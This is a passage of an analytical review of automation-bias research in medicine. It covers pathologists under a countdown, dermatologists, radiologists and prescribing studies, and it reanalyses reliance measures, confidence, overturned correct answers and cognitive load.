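The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, whatever its direction. The table applies both formulas to a pathologist who estimates 40% unaided and then sees the AI's estimate of 20%.

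| Final answer | What the reader did | Weight of advice | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | kept the first estimate | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | moved halfway to the advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | adopted the advice | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | went past the advice | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 50 | moved away from the advice | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 60 | moved further away | −1 | 0.33 |

If the unaided estimate is 40 and the AI's estimate is 20, a final answer of 30 is 10 points from each, so reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. A final answer of 50 is 10 points from the unaided estimate and 30 from the AI's, so reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25. This reader moved away from the AI's estimate but still gets a positive reliance score, which would be higher if the reader moved further away. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not show the direction of the change. They also dropped a reading only if all three numbers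 were identical, so a reader who estimated 20, saw the AI's estimate of 20 and then answered 30 would score 0.5.

Because of the two-week gap between estimates, the formula also counts ordinary variation in a pathologist's own judgement as reliance. Two pathologists often differ by 20 points on this task, and one pathologist will also differ from their own earlier estimate. Someone who ignored the AI completely and looked at the image again might say 34 instead of 40, which scores 6 ÷ (14 + 6), or 0.3.

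As a check, the researchers fitted a regression that keeps the direction of the change. It predicts the AI-aided answer from a weighted combination of the unaided estimate and the AI's estimate. Over all 560 AI-aided readings, the weights were 0.55 for the unaided estimate and 0.44 for the AI's estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the 0.44 as anchoring bias, which means giving too much weight to the first number one sees. But using advice isn't a bias if the advice is informative. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes this objection to an earlier experiment that Rosbach and colleagues cite. In that experiment, each change that made people less likely to follow the AI's errors also made them less likely to follow its correct answers. In the pathology experiment, participants' average error fell when they had the AI, so the weight they gave it did not hurt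 their accuracy overall.

Participants also seem to have given bad advice less weight. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own unaided estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference is regression to the mean, which also distorted the chest X-ray data. The AI tends to be closer to the truth when the participant's first estimate was unusually poor. In those cases, a second look without any advice would probably have brought the participant closer to the truth, and so to the AI's estimate.

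### What changed when the countdown was running

Errors in the table are the average distance from the true percentage, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Error, unaided | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Error with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Average reliance | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight on the unaided estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Correct readings overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
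| Error in the overturned readings | 19.42 | 27.79 |

The rise in average reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.017) and is the experiment's best evidence that hurried readers rely more on AI. The 2024 papers put the two averages at 0.49 and 0.55, a difference of almost the same size. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure uses up mental resources, so people let the system do more of the work.

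Erratic first estimates could explain at least part of the rise. Each participant started both rounds with the same set of images and the same time condition, so the images they read with the AI against the countdown were ones they had also read unaided against the countdown. Those hurried first estimates were less accurate and probably more erratic. A second estimate tends to be further from an erratic first one, which raises the reliance score even if the reader pays the AI no more attention.

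The regression weights have the same weakness. A participant's first estimate only roughly predicts the unaided estimate they would make two weeks later. The AI's estimate also contains information about the image, so the regression attributes to the AI some of the effect of the participant's own second look. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, participants and the AI both make errors with a standard deviation of 15, and half of the variance in a participant's errors recurs at the next reading. A participant who gave the AI a weight of 0.25 would appear to give it 0.41. If the countdown worsened unaided estimates as much as it did in the experiment, the apparent weight would rise to about 0.46 with no change in how the participant used the AI. The observed rise was from 0.41 to 0.48.

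These assumptions are invented, and the calculation doesn't rule out an effect of the countdown. To test for one, researchers could collect all the unaided estimates without a countdown, so that both conditions start from equally good first readings. They could also withhold the AI on some images in the second round to see how much people's estimates change without it.

### Thirty-eight overturned readings

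To count overturned readings, the researchers had to class each estimate as right or wrong. They set the cutoff at 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the cutoff as the true value.

By this standard, participants switched to the AI's side of the cut-off 67 times. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The switches therefore did slightly more harm than good at the cut-off that matters for the test, even though the AI brought the average estimate closer to the truth. With only 67 switches, the difference could easily be due to chance.

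Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* that the countdown did not change how often these harmful switches happened but made them more severe. Both findings are based on 38 switches, 19 in each condition, and on descriptive statistics, because the researchers judged the numbers unsuitable for their usual tests.

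The two equal counts are weak evidence that the countdown had no effect, because both are small. Assuming the readings are independent, the data are compatible with the countdown having cut the rate of overturned readings by nearly half or raised it by about 85%. Rosbach and colleagues accept that they may have had too few cases to detect a change.

The evidence that the countdown made errors larger is no firmer. The average error in the overturned readings was 8.4 points larger under the countdown, but individual errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points. By a rough calculation, the difference is about 1.35 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points smaller to 21 points larger. The 19 cases in each condition also came from different mixtures of readers and images. One image on which the AI was badly wrong could have raised the countdown average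 if it contributed more cases to that group.

The researchers attribute the larger errors to greater reliance on the AI, which rose from 0.58 to 0.65 within the overturned readings, but this can explain only part of the 8.4-point difference. If a reader and the AI are 40 points apart, moving an extra 0.07 of the way toward the AI changes the answer by less than 3 points. Even if they are 100 points apart, the answer changes by only 7. Averages of ratios don't convert exactly into points, but most of the difference must come from something else, such as worse advice or worse first estimates in those 19 cases.

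The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. A participant who estimates 24% at first and 26% two weeks later has crossed the cutoff, and if the AI was wrong on that image, the change counts as an overturned reading. The Swedish participants who diagnosed ear infections abandoned about 9% of their correct readings even when the AI agreed with them. The equivalent figure for the pathologists would show how much of their switching was ordinary variation.

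### Why 7% understates the risk

The 38 overturned readings are 7% of all 560 readings with the AI. The share is larger when counting only the readings in which the participant was right and the AI was wrong, as with reader B in the earlier invented example.

Rosbach and colleagues don't report how many such readings there were, but we can set a rough lower limit on the rate. The AI gave everyone the same estimate for a given image, so each image it put on the wrong side of 25% accounts for 28 readings. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images, and accurate estimates are seldom on the wrong side, which leaves about ten images, or 280 readings. If the AI was wrong about all ten, and every participant had been right about them unaided, the rate would be 38 out of 280, or 14%.

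The true rate is probably higher, because an AI can misjudge a percentage badly without crossing the 25% line and because participants also made their own mistakes. If the AI was on the wrong side of that line for five images, and participants were right unaided in 80% of those readings, they gave up 38 of 112 correct readings, or 34%. The team has published the anonymised data, so anyone could calculate the exact rate.

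*Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026), a trade magazine article by the medical officer of a pathology software company, misreads the 7% as 7 out of every 100 cases in which a pathologist had first been right. A laboratory manager who believed this would think that pathologists withstand wrong advice 93% of the time. The 7% is also hard to compare with the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review, because all of these figures depend on how often each system was wrong, though Rosbach and colleagues take the match as a sign that automation bias is similar across specialties.

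### Experience and confidence

The researchers used a further regression to relate reliance to participants' experience and confidence:

reliance = 0.51 − 0.06 × experience − 0.03 × unaided confidence + 0.08 × confidence with AI

The experience scale runs from 0 (under five years) to 3 (over 15 years). Participants rated their confidence after every image, and the formula converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 4.

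The least and most experienced groups are three steps apart, so the model predicts a gap in reliance of 0.18, with a 95% range of about 0.06 to 0.27. For participants of average confidence, it predicts reliance of 0.65 in the most junior group and 0.47 in the most senior. If a pathologist from each group starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 20% and moves toward it, the junior ends at about 27% and the senior at about 31%. That four-point difference is small compared with the usual disagreement between pathologists.

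The association is fairly solid, since its p-value would be about 0.003 even if one counted the 28 people rather than the 549 readings. But only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the gap of 0.18 comes mainly from extending a line through the more experienced participants. The comparison is mostly between people with five to ten years' experience and people with more than 15.

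The effect of experience is less clear. If senior pathologists' estimates vary less from one week to the next, they will score lower on reliance even if they resist the AI no more than their juniors do. The model also combines good and bad advice, so it doesn't show that senior participants overturned fewer correct readings. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced readers may underuse accurate advice. If they do, the pathology result would fit the chest X-ray experiment, in which years of experience didn't predict who gained or lost from the AI.

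Confidence in the unaided estimate had a weaker association with reliance. Predicted reliance fell by 0.12 from the lowest to the highest confidence rating, and the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.050). The direction fits the usual expectation that more confident readers rely less on AI.

Confidence with the AI had the largest coefficient, with predicted reliance rising by 0.32 from the lowest to the highest confidence rating. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI may follow it more. However, participants rated their confidence after submitting their answer, so following the AI may also have made them more confident. A pathologist who sees that the AI's estimate is close to their own may settle on the AI's number and feel surer because the two agreed, which would produce both high confidence and a high reliance score.

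The reliance formula makes this more likely. If a reader estimates 40, the AI estimates 38 and the reader settles on 38, reliance is 1, although the answer moved only two points. The model also adjusts for unaided confidence, so its coefficient for confidence with the AI partly reflects who became more confident between the two rounds. Seeing an AI's estimate does seem to raise pathologists' confidence in this task. In *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction* (Frei, Oberson and colleagues, 2023), 69 pathologists estimated tumour percentages before and after seeing an AI's estimate, and their average confidence rose from 3.67 to 4.17 out of 5.

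### When the AI repeats the reader's mistake

A count of overturned readings leaves out cases where the reader was already wrong and the AI agreed. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues studied these false confirmations using data from the same 28 participants. They counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than five points from the truth.

The researchers first looked at 216 AI-aided readings in which the AI's estimate and the participant's estimates before and after seeing it were all wrong in the same direction. For every ten points between the AI's estimate and the participant's unaided one, the final answer was about six points from the AI's. They recognised that this alone doesn't show confirmation bias, since a participant who always gave the AI about 39% of the weight would produce the same pattern.

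They therefore compared advice within 15 points of a participant's wrong estimate with advice further away. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the 78 readings with close advice and 0.43 in the 139 with distant advice. Participants were also more confident when the advice was close (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24).

The difference in weights is too uncertain to support much of the argument. When the AI's estimate is close to the participant's, a regression can hardly separate their effects on the final answer, and the standard error of the 0.60 is 0.17. The gap between the two weights is only about one standard error. The researchers also selected the two groups differently, requiring the errors to be in the same direction only when the advice was close. The difference in confidence is more convincing, although images on which a pathologist and an AI roughly agree may be easier to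 judge.

If agreement makes people surer of a wrong answer, the AI can do harm that neither the reliance score nor the count of overturned readings would capture. A pathologist who estimates 35% when the true figure is 20%, and feels surer because the AI agrees, has less reason to ask a colleague or look again before sending the sample for sequencing.

The researchers had expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, but concluded that it weakened the bias because the coefficient linking the two distances fell from 0.65 to 0.56. However, for someone who gives the AI a constant weight, this coefficient is one minus that weight, so the fall could equally mean that the weight rose from 0.35 to 0.44. The fall may therefore be another measure of the same increase in apparent reliance, and it is only about 1.4 standard errors.

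### Countdowns and caseloads

Rosbach and colleagues point out that hospital pathologists are short of time because they have many specimens to examine, not because each one has its own countdown. A pathologist with a long list can spend five seconds on an easy sample and save several minutes for a difficult one, which may be the one the AI gets wrong. The timer in the study prevented this, but examining ten images at a desk is also less tiring than a full day's work, and the researchers list sleep and workplace mood among the pressures they left out.

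The countdown may also have been fairly mild. Pathologists normally make these estimates at a glance, and when participants used the AI, their average confidence was almost the same with the timer (3.63) as without it (3.65). The timer made unaided estimates less accurate by less than two points, which was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.045). Participants had no clinical information about the patients and no other views of the tissue, which the researchers think may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

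## Does confidence in one's own reading protect against wrong advice?

In the countdown experiment, pathologists who were surer of their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI. That helps only if they were surer of their right estimates than of their wrong ones. Other experiments show fairly consistently that confident readers keep their answers more often, but it is much less clear that those answers are right, especially on difficult images.

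Researchers measure confidence in several ways, but only readers' confidence in each case, recorded before they see the AI's output, can settle whether confidence protects against wrong advice. Confidence recorded afterward can't, because the AI may have produced it. Self-rated skill, which the Cologne study recorded, is no substitute and is also a poor guide to ability. *Improving the relationship between confidence and competence*, a review written for radiology training, finds only a weak correlation between physicians' opinions of their own abilities and outside assessments.

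### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

The usual explanation of why doubtful readers defer comes from research on industrial control by John Lee and Neville Moray. For *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. In simplified form, the model is:

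use the machine if trust in the machine + personal bias > confidence in oneself

The personal bias is a lasting preference for or against automation, and Lee found that it matched people's general attitudes. Trust, self-confidence and personal bias together explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. The full model also accounted for earlier trials, because a fault affected people's trust for several trials afterwards.

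Suppose a radiologist has a trust of six out of ten in an AI and a personal bias of zero. The radiologist will keep an answer if their confidence in it is eight and give it up if their confidence is four. If the AI reports a finding with 99% certainty, the radiologist's trust on that scan may rise to nine, and they will give up even the answer they held with a confidence of eight.

The model doesn't transfer perfectly from factories to hospitals. The plant operators rated their general ability to control the plant, which is closer to self-rated skill than to confidence in one diagnosis. They could also watch the controllers fail, whereas a radiologist may not find out for months whether the AI was right. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See write that workload, perceived risk and the effort of using the machine also affect whether people use it, and that people short of time may not use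 even a machine they trust.

The model predicts when people will defer, but not whether they should. The inequality applies even when a radiologist trusts a poor AI too much or is sure of a wrong diagnosis.

### What confidence prevents and what it costs

Suppose readers give up 5% of the answers they are confident in and 40% of the others. In 100 cases where the reader is right and the AI is wrong, Reader C is confident in 80 and gives up 12 correct answers (four of the 80 and eight of the other 20). Reader D is confident in only 30 and gives up about 30 correct answers. C's confidence seems to protect well against wrong advice.

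The readers might also see another 100 cases in which they are wrong and the AI is right. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, C is again confident in 80 and accepts only 12 corrections, while D accepts about 30. The table also includes reader E, who is confident more often when right, and reader F, who is confident more often when wrong. In the table, anyone who gives up an answer is assumed to adopt the AI's.

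| Reader | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 12 | 12 | 100 of 200 |
| D | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 100 of 200 |
| E | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 12 | 29.5 | 117.5 of 200 |
| F | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 29.5 | 12 | 82.5 of 200 |

C and D finish exactly where they started, with 100 right answers. With equal numbers of both kinds of case, the number of right answers gained depends only on the difference between the two confidence rates:

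gain = 35 × (share confident when right − share confident when wrong)

The 35 is the gap in percentage points between the two switching rates. For reader E, the gain is 35 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 17.5.

The overall level of confidence matters only when the AI is right in more or fewer than half of the disagreements. If it is right in 150 of the 200, C gains 12 right answers and D gains 29.5, and if it is right in only 50, they lose the same numbers. Being confident about everything therefore limits both the damage from a bad AI and the benefit from a good one.

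### Dermatologists who changed their minds

Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), in *Do physicians value decision support?*, asked 52 dermatologists to rate how malignant the skin lesions in 25 images looked and to decide whether to remove each one. The dermatologists could revise their decisions after seeing a computer system's rating and recommendation. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their diagnosis in 24% of cases. They were significantly less likely to change it when they had been confident. More experienced dermatologists also changed their diagnoses less often, though the correlation was slight.

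The 24% measures reliance. Dreiseitl and Binder call it susceptibility to change, but their abstract doesn't separate changes that corrected a mistake from changes that introduced one. The confident dermatologists may have resembled reader E, who resists advice mostly when it is wrong, or reader C, who resists all advice.

A much larger experiment on skin cancer has the same gap. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. They chose one of seven diagnoses for each image, first alone and then with help. Showing them the AI's probability for each diagnosis helped most, raising their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%.

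Participants changed 14.7% of the diagnoses they were confident in and 37.5% of the others. These rates cover all the images, including those where the AI agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to change. Participants were probably confident more often on easy images, where the AI also agreed with them more often, so part of the difference may come from how easy the images were.

The figures for experts (more than ten years' experience) avoid this problem because they cover only disagreements. Experts accepted the advice in 29.8% of disagreements when they were confident (95% range 14.1% to 45.4%) and in 53.9% when they were not (33.2% to 74.7%). There were only 15 experts, and the difference is about two standard errors if the rates are treated as independent. The least experienced participants tended to accept contradictory advice even when they were confident.

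Tschandl and colleagues classed an answer as confident if it came faster than that participant's average, and did not ask participants how confident they were. Speed is a reasonable proxy, since people tend to answer quickly when an image looks familiar, but a quick answer can also come from impatience. Someone who rushed through an image and then dismissed the AI just as quickly would count as a confident reader who resisted advice.

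The AI's certainty also affected participants' decisions. They switched to its top diagnosis in 685 of 1,313 disagreements (52%), and did so more often when the AI gave that diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. Lee's model would predict this if people trust a more certain AI more. When participants kept their own diagnosis, the AI had usually ranked it second or third.

### Faulty advice and confident experts

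Tschandl and colleagues then tested wrong advice directly, with 155 participants. On some images that the AI had diagnosed correctly, they rearranged its probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the AI's ordinary advice and fell by 6.3 points with the faulty advice. Participants at every level of experience, including the 14 with more than ten years, did worse with the faulty advice than alone.

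A fall of 6.3 points is fairly small. If participants were right unaided about as often as in the main experiment, it amounts to a net loss of roughly one correct diagnosis in ten. They switched in 52% of disagreements when the AI made its ordinary predictions, so they probably recognised many of the faulty ones as implausible. Like the invented errors in Cologne, these faulty predictions might have been less convincing than a real AI's mistakes.

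The paper breaks down the results with faulty advice by experience, not by confidence, so it doesn't show that confident participants resisted it better. The switching rates for confident and unconfident answers come from the main experiment, where the AI was usually right.

In that experiment, the AI's help hardly changed experts' accuracy when they were confident (−0.7 points, 95% range −6.8 to 5.4), although they switched to its diagnosis in three out of ten disagreements. Their helpful and harmful switches must have roughly cancelled out. When they were not confident, the AI's help raised their accuracy by 13.4 points. Experts therefore seem to have gained from advice mainly when they doubted themselves, and may have lost some correct diagnoses by listening when they were confident.

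A newer experiment measured both confidence and the acceptance of wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the experiment, which Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from a large language model. One version of the model worked from radiologists' written descriptions and was right in 76% of cases, while the other worked from the images and was right in only 27%.

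Confident readers were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.80), as were expert readers (0.54). For a reader who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions, these odds ratios correspond to accepting about 44% and 35% of them. AuntMinnie describes expertise as the stronger protection, but the comparison depends on how large an increase in confidence the 0.80 represents, which the article doesn't give.

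A well-argued explanation, by contrast, raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model misdiagnosed a tumour of the lung's lining as a different kind of cancer and gave a persuasive explanation, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

This is the most direct evidence that confidence protects readers from wrong advice, but AuntMinnie gives no figure for whether confident readers also rejected more of the right suggestions. If they rejected more of both to the same extent, their confidence was no better than that of reader C in the worked example.

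### Residents who became surer without becoming much more accurate

In the Romanian study *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten mammography residents rated their confidence from one to five after each unaided reading. Four weeks later, they saw the same mammograms with the AI's output and their own original categories and confidence ratings.

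Residents changed the category in 23.3% and 27.0% of readings when their confidence had been at the lowest two levels, and in 3.6% when it had been at the highest. The invented rates of 40% and 5% in the worked example are therefore plausible. As in the skin cancer experiment, some of the difference may come from the images, because residents changed 20.0% of their categories when the AI indicated high suspicion and 5.4% when it found nothing.

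After seeing the AI's advice, residents kept their category but changed how sure they were of it in 325 readings. They had to choose a reason for each change, and in 271 of these readings (83.4%) they said they trusted the AI over their initial judgment. In only 18 did they say the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed the category itself, the two reasons were about equally common, with trust chosen for 70 of 216 changes and something overlooked for 79.

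The wording of the options may exaggerate this. Residents could choose trusting the AI over their own judgment, an overlooked finding, or "other/unclear". No option specifically described feeling reassured because the AI agreed, so the 83.4% who chose the first probably includes many residents who felt that way. The residents also did no second reading without the AI, so some of their added confidence may have come from seeing the same mammogram and their own earlier answer again.

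Whatever its source, confidence rose much more than accuracy. The share of readings with a confidence of four or five rose from 70.0% before the AI to 81.3% afterwards. Exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. These totals imply that at least a third of the confident readings before the AI, and at least 41% of those afterwards, differed from the experts' category. Many of these differences will have been minor, since about nine in ten readings were within one category of the experts' answer.

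Of the 216 changes of category, 131 moved closer to the experts and 80 moved further away. The researchers did not deliberately give wrong advice, so not all of the 80 can be counted as cases of the AI misleading someone. The added confidence may partly be false reassurance, as in the countdown experiment, where pathologists were more confident in wrong estimates when the AI's estimates were close to their own.

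### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

Psychologists distinguish two ways in which confidence can match accuracy. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their overall performance, while resolution is how well it separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

Imagine readers G and H, who are each right in 70 of 100 cases. G reports 70% confidence in every case, which is perfect calibration, but G can't use those ratings to tell which 30 answers are wrong. H reports 95% confidence in every right answer and 85% in every wrong one. H is overconfident by 22 points on average but has perfect resolution, and could find all 30 mistakes by rechecking every answer rated below 90%.

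The gain in the worked example depends on resolution, which means being confident more often when right than when wrong. Teaching G to be more or less confident in general would make G resemble reader C or reader D, but G would be no better at judging when to follow the AI's advice.

Resolution may be worst on the hardest cases, where it would help most. Gueta (2026), writing for the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in *Radiology* led by Eyal Bercovich and Rakefet Ackerman. In it, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, judged whether each of 48 X-rays showed a bone tumour or normal bone. On the hardest X-rays, participants were right about 37% of the time, but their confidence was still about 80%.

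Participants were choosing between two answers, so guessing would have made them right about half the time. Their accuracy on the hard X-rays was only 37%, so those X-rays must have looked like the wrong answer to most people rather than just unclear, which would also explain why people felt sure. The figure may be somewhat too low if the researchers identified the hard X-rays by how many participants misread them, but that wouldn't explain why confidence remained so high.

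The task as Gueta describes it involved no AI. If an AI had disagreed with a participant, exactly one of them would have been right, because there were only two possible answers. Even an AI no more accurate than the participants on these X-rays would be right in half of the disagreements, provided that its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. Yet a participant who was 80% sure would usually reject its answer. If the same feature of the image misled both the AI and the participant, they would agree on the wrong answer, and the participant would not be prompted to look again.

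Participants' confidence was too high on average, but they may still have been more confident in the 37% of answers they got right than in the 63% they got wrong. Gueta's article also does not report the radiologists' accuracy on the hard X-rays separately, and most participants were not radiologists.

Overconfidence is sometimes smaller. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* tested 68 medical students, residents and board-certified dermatologists on 50 images. Participants at every career stage were overconfident, and the students' confidence matched their accuracy least well. But on the ten melanomas, average confidence exceeded accuracy by only about six points (69.2% versus 62.8%). Participants still made potentially serious mistakes, recommending no action for 12.1% of the melanoma cases.

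*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* cites earlier research by Meyer and colleagues in which doctors' overconfidence grew as cases became harder, although the researchers had expected confidence to fall along with accuracy. The paper suggests that judging one's own answer takes the same knowledge as reaching it. A doctor who doesn't know that two diseases look alike, for example, may mistake one for the other and see no reason to doubt the diagnosis.

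### When a confident reader should ignore the AI

If confidence depends on knowledge in this way, it should protect specialists on familiar problems, while a beginner may feel just as sure but be unable to justify their reading when the software disagrees. That would fit the Munich results, where false marks reduced the residents' certainty but not the neuroradiologists'.

Tschandl and colleagues propose that experts who are confident in a diagnosis should ignore the AI or not use it at all. In their experiment, experts would have lost almost nothing by following this rule, because the AI didn't improve their confident diagnoses, and the rule would have protected those diagnoses from faulty advice. The rule is riskier for beginners, because their confidence is a less reliable sign that they are right.

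How well the rule works also depends on the images. Tschandl and colleagues had left out controversial lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, and experts may be most often confident but wrong about these. On X-rays like the hardest ones in the Haifa study, readers who ignored the AI whenever they felt confident would keep most of their mistakes. For such X-rays, a disagreement with the AI would be a good reason to look again or ask a colleague, however sure the reader felt.

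## Cognitive load and time pressure in prescribing and laboratory tasks

Apart from the pathology countdown, the imaging experiments described so far did not vary how busy readers were. Prescribing researchers have varied workload in simulations, where they can lengthen a patient's history, interrupt the doctor or set a time limit, and decide in advance when the computer will be wrong. However, their software imitates an older kind of decision support rather than diagnostic AI. It follows fixed rules, such as warning that two drugs interact, so a doctor can check its advice in a drug reference. A radiologist usually has no similar reference to check when an AI marks a spot on a scan.

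### General practitioners who gave up a correct prescription

Goddard planned to test time pressure in an experiment that was part of a doctoral thesis and was published as a journal article in 2014. Half of the general practitioners (GPs) would have worked under a time limit, but the first round of recruitment produced only one participant, and Goddard dropped the limit to save the rest of the study. After emails to about 3,000 GPs and appeals through personal contacts, 26 GPs completed the experiment. Without the time limit, it provides no evidence about time pressure, but it did examine the difficulty of the cases and the GPs' experience, trust and confidence.

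Each GP prescribed for 20 written cases. After each prescription they rated their confidence, saw the software's suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion was wrong in six cases. Overall, the software raised the share of correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58.3%. The GPs corrected 68 wrong prescriptions and replaced 27 correct ones with wrong ones.

Those 27 reversals are 5.2% of all 520 prescriptions, the rate Goddard reports. But the advice was wrong in only 156 cases, and the GPs would have been right unaided in about half of these. If all the reversals followed wrong advice, the GPs abandoned roughly 34% of the correct prescriptions that the software contradicted. By the same reasoning, they accepted about 38% of its corrections, so they followed good and bad advice almost equally often.

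Harder cases lowered the GPs' accuracy and confidence, but did not significantly change the number of correct prescriptions they gave up. That comparison may hide an effect. The GPs had fewer correct prescriptions to give up in the hard cases, so a similar number given up would mean a higher rate.

GPs with more years of practice changed their prescriptions less often (a correlation of −0.61). The 14 GPs with two to 12 years' experience also gave up more correct prescriptions than the 12 with 15 to 40 years. The p-value for that difference was 0.07, apparently from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.14. Years of practice were not significantly related to accuracy before or after the advice. As with the pathologists, the evidence that experienced GPs relied less on the software is stronger than the evidence that they resisted its mistakes.

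The GPs' confidence averaged 3.76 out of six for prescriptions they later changed and 4.5 for those they kept. Trust in prescribing software in general made no difference. GPs who said afterwards that they trusted this simulator had changed more prescriptions, although they may have reported trusting it because they had followed its advice. The four GPs who called the simulator unreliable had all still changed prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two of them had abandoned at least one that was correct.

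### Longer prescribing tasks and interruptions

Lyell and colleagues varied the workload of 120 medical students in two ways. Short scenarios listed three drugs to prescribe and six pieces of information, such as symptoms, allergies and the drugs themselves, while long ones listed eight drugs and 17 pieces. They also interrupted the students with a dose calculation in some of the short scenarios. One drug in every scenario was dangerous for the patient. When the software was wrong, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one, which the students often withheld.

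| | Short | Short, interrupted | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug, no software | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Missed the dangerous drug, no warning from the software | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Withheld the safe drug, no software | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Withheld the safe drug, false alarm | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

The faulty software raised the share of students who missed the dangerous drug by 33 percentage points in the short scenarios and 27 in the long ones. A rough calculation that treats the conditions as independent suggests that the longer task could have changed this harm by anything from a 23-point reduction to a 10-point increase. A modest increase is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

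Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two lengths were too similar in difficulty, because students working without software missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs in both. The interruptions may also have been too mild. Unlike a junior doctor called away to another patient, the students had plenty of time to resume their work, and their half-finished order was still on the screen.

### Students who missed the danger had a lower load

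The students found the long scenarios significantly more demanding, according to a 2018 analysis of cognitive load (how much mental work a task takes) in the same experiment. Students who missed the dangerous drug had a significantly lower load than those who caught it, but there was no such difference for students who withheld the safe drug. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) summarise these findings in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*.

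The students who made errors had lower cognitive load, the opposite of what we would expect if overload caused automation bias. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that their load was low because they let the software do the checking and so put less effort into the task. But a weaker form of the same pattern appeared when students had no software, so some may have been trying less hard throughout.

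A study of conversational AI gives another reason not to treat a light load as a sign of safety. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes how Ong and colleagues had clinicians work through difficult eye cases with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, the clinicians rated the work as less burdensome and felt more confident, even in cases where they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their burden also fell in other cases, so a light load did not distinguish the errors from the rest.

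The 2019 paper examined how the students checked the software. They could open a drug reference within the prescribing system, and the researchers recorded which pages they read and for how long. In scenarios where students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no software, 27% when the software was wrong and 18% when it was right. Students who did not open the page about the relevant drug made more errors.

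Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think that reduced checking very probably caused errors. The experiment can't establish this, because students chose what to look up, and a student who already suspected a drug had more reason to open its page. Even among students who opened the page that contradicted a false alarm, 45.9% still withheld the safe drug. They may have read the page without taking it in.

Students spent less time checking each drug when a scenario included more of them. The median time per scenario rose from 2 minutes 45 seconds with three drugs to 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight, but the share of time spent on the reference fell from 33.6% to 19.5%. That is roughly 55 seconds of reading for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight, or 18 and 8 seconds per drug. These reading times are approximate because they combine a median with an average, and the shares exclude scenarios where students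 never opened the reference. But students opened the relevant pages about as often in the long scenarios as in the short ones, which may be why their errors did not increase.

None of the students had a time limit. They checked too little even though they could have taken as long as they liked.

### How hard the advice is to check

How busy people are may matter less than how hard a particular piece of advice is to check. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies of people working with automation, six of them in health care. They found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically when the task was a diagnosis and the advice was hard to check. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) had usually thought the bias arose only when people were doing several tasks at once.

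For example, a doctor can check a warning about a penicillin allergy by glancing at the patient's allergy list. To check a warning that a dose is too high for a patient with poor kidney function, the doctor has to find the latest blood test, look up the dose limits and compare the two. A doctor with only one patient may still accept the kidney warning without checking it, while a much busier doctor may catch a false allergy warning. Workload still matters in this account, because the checks for several tasks seem to add up.

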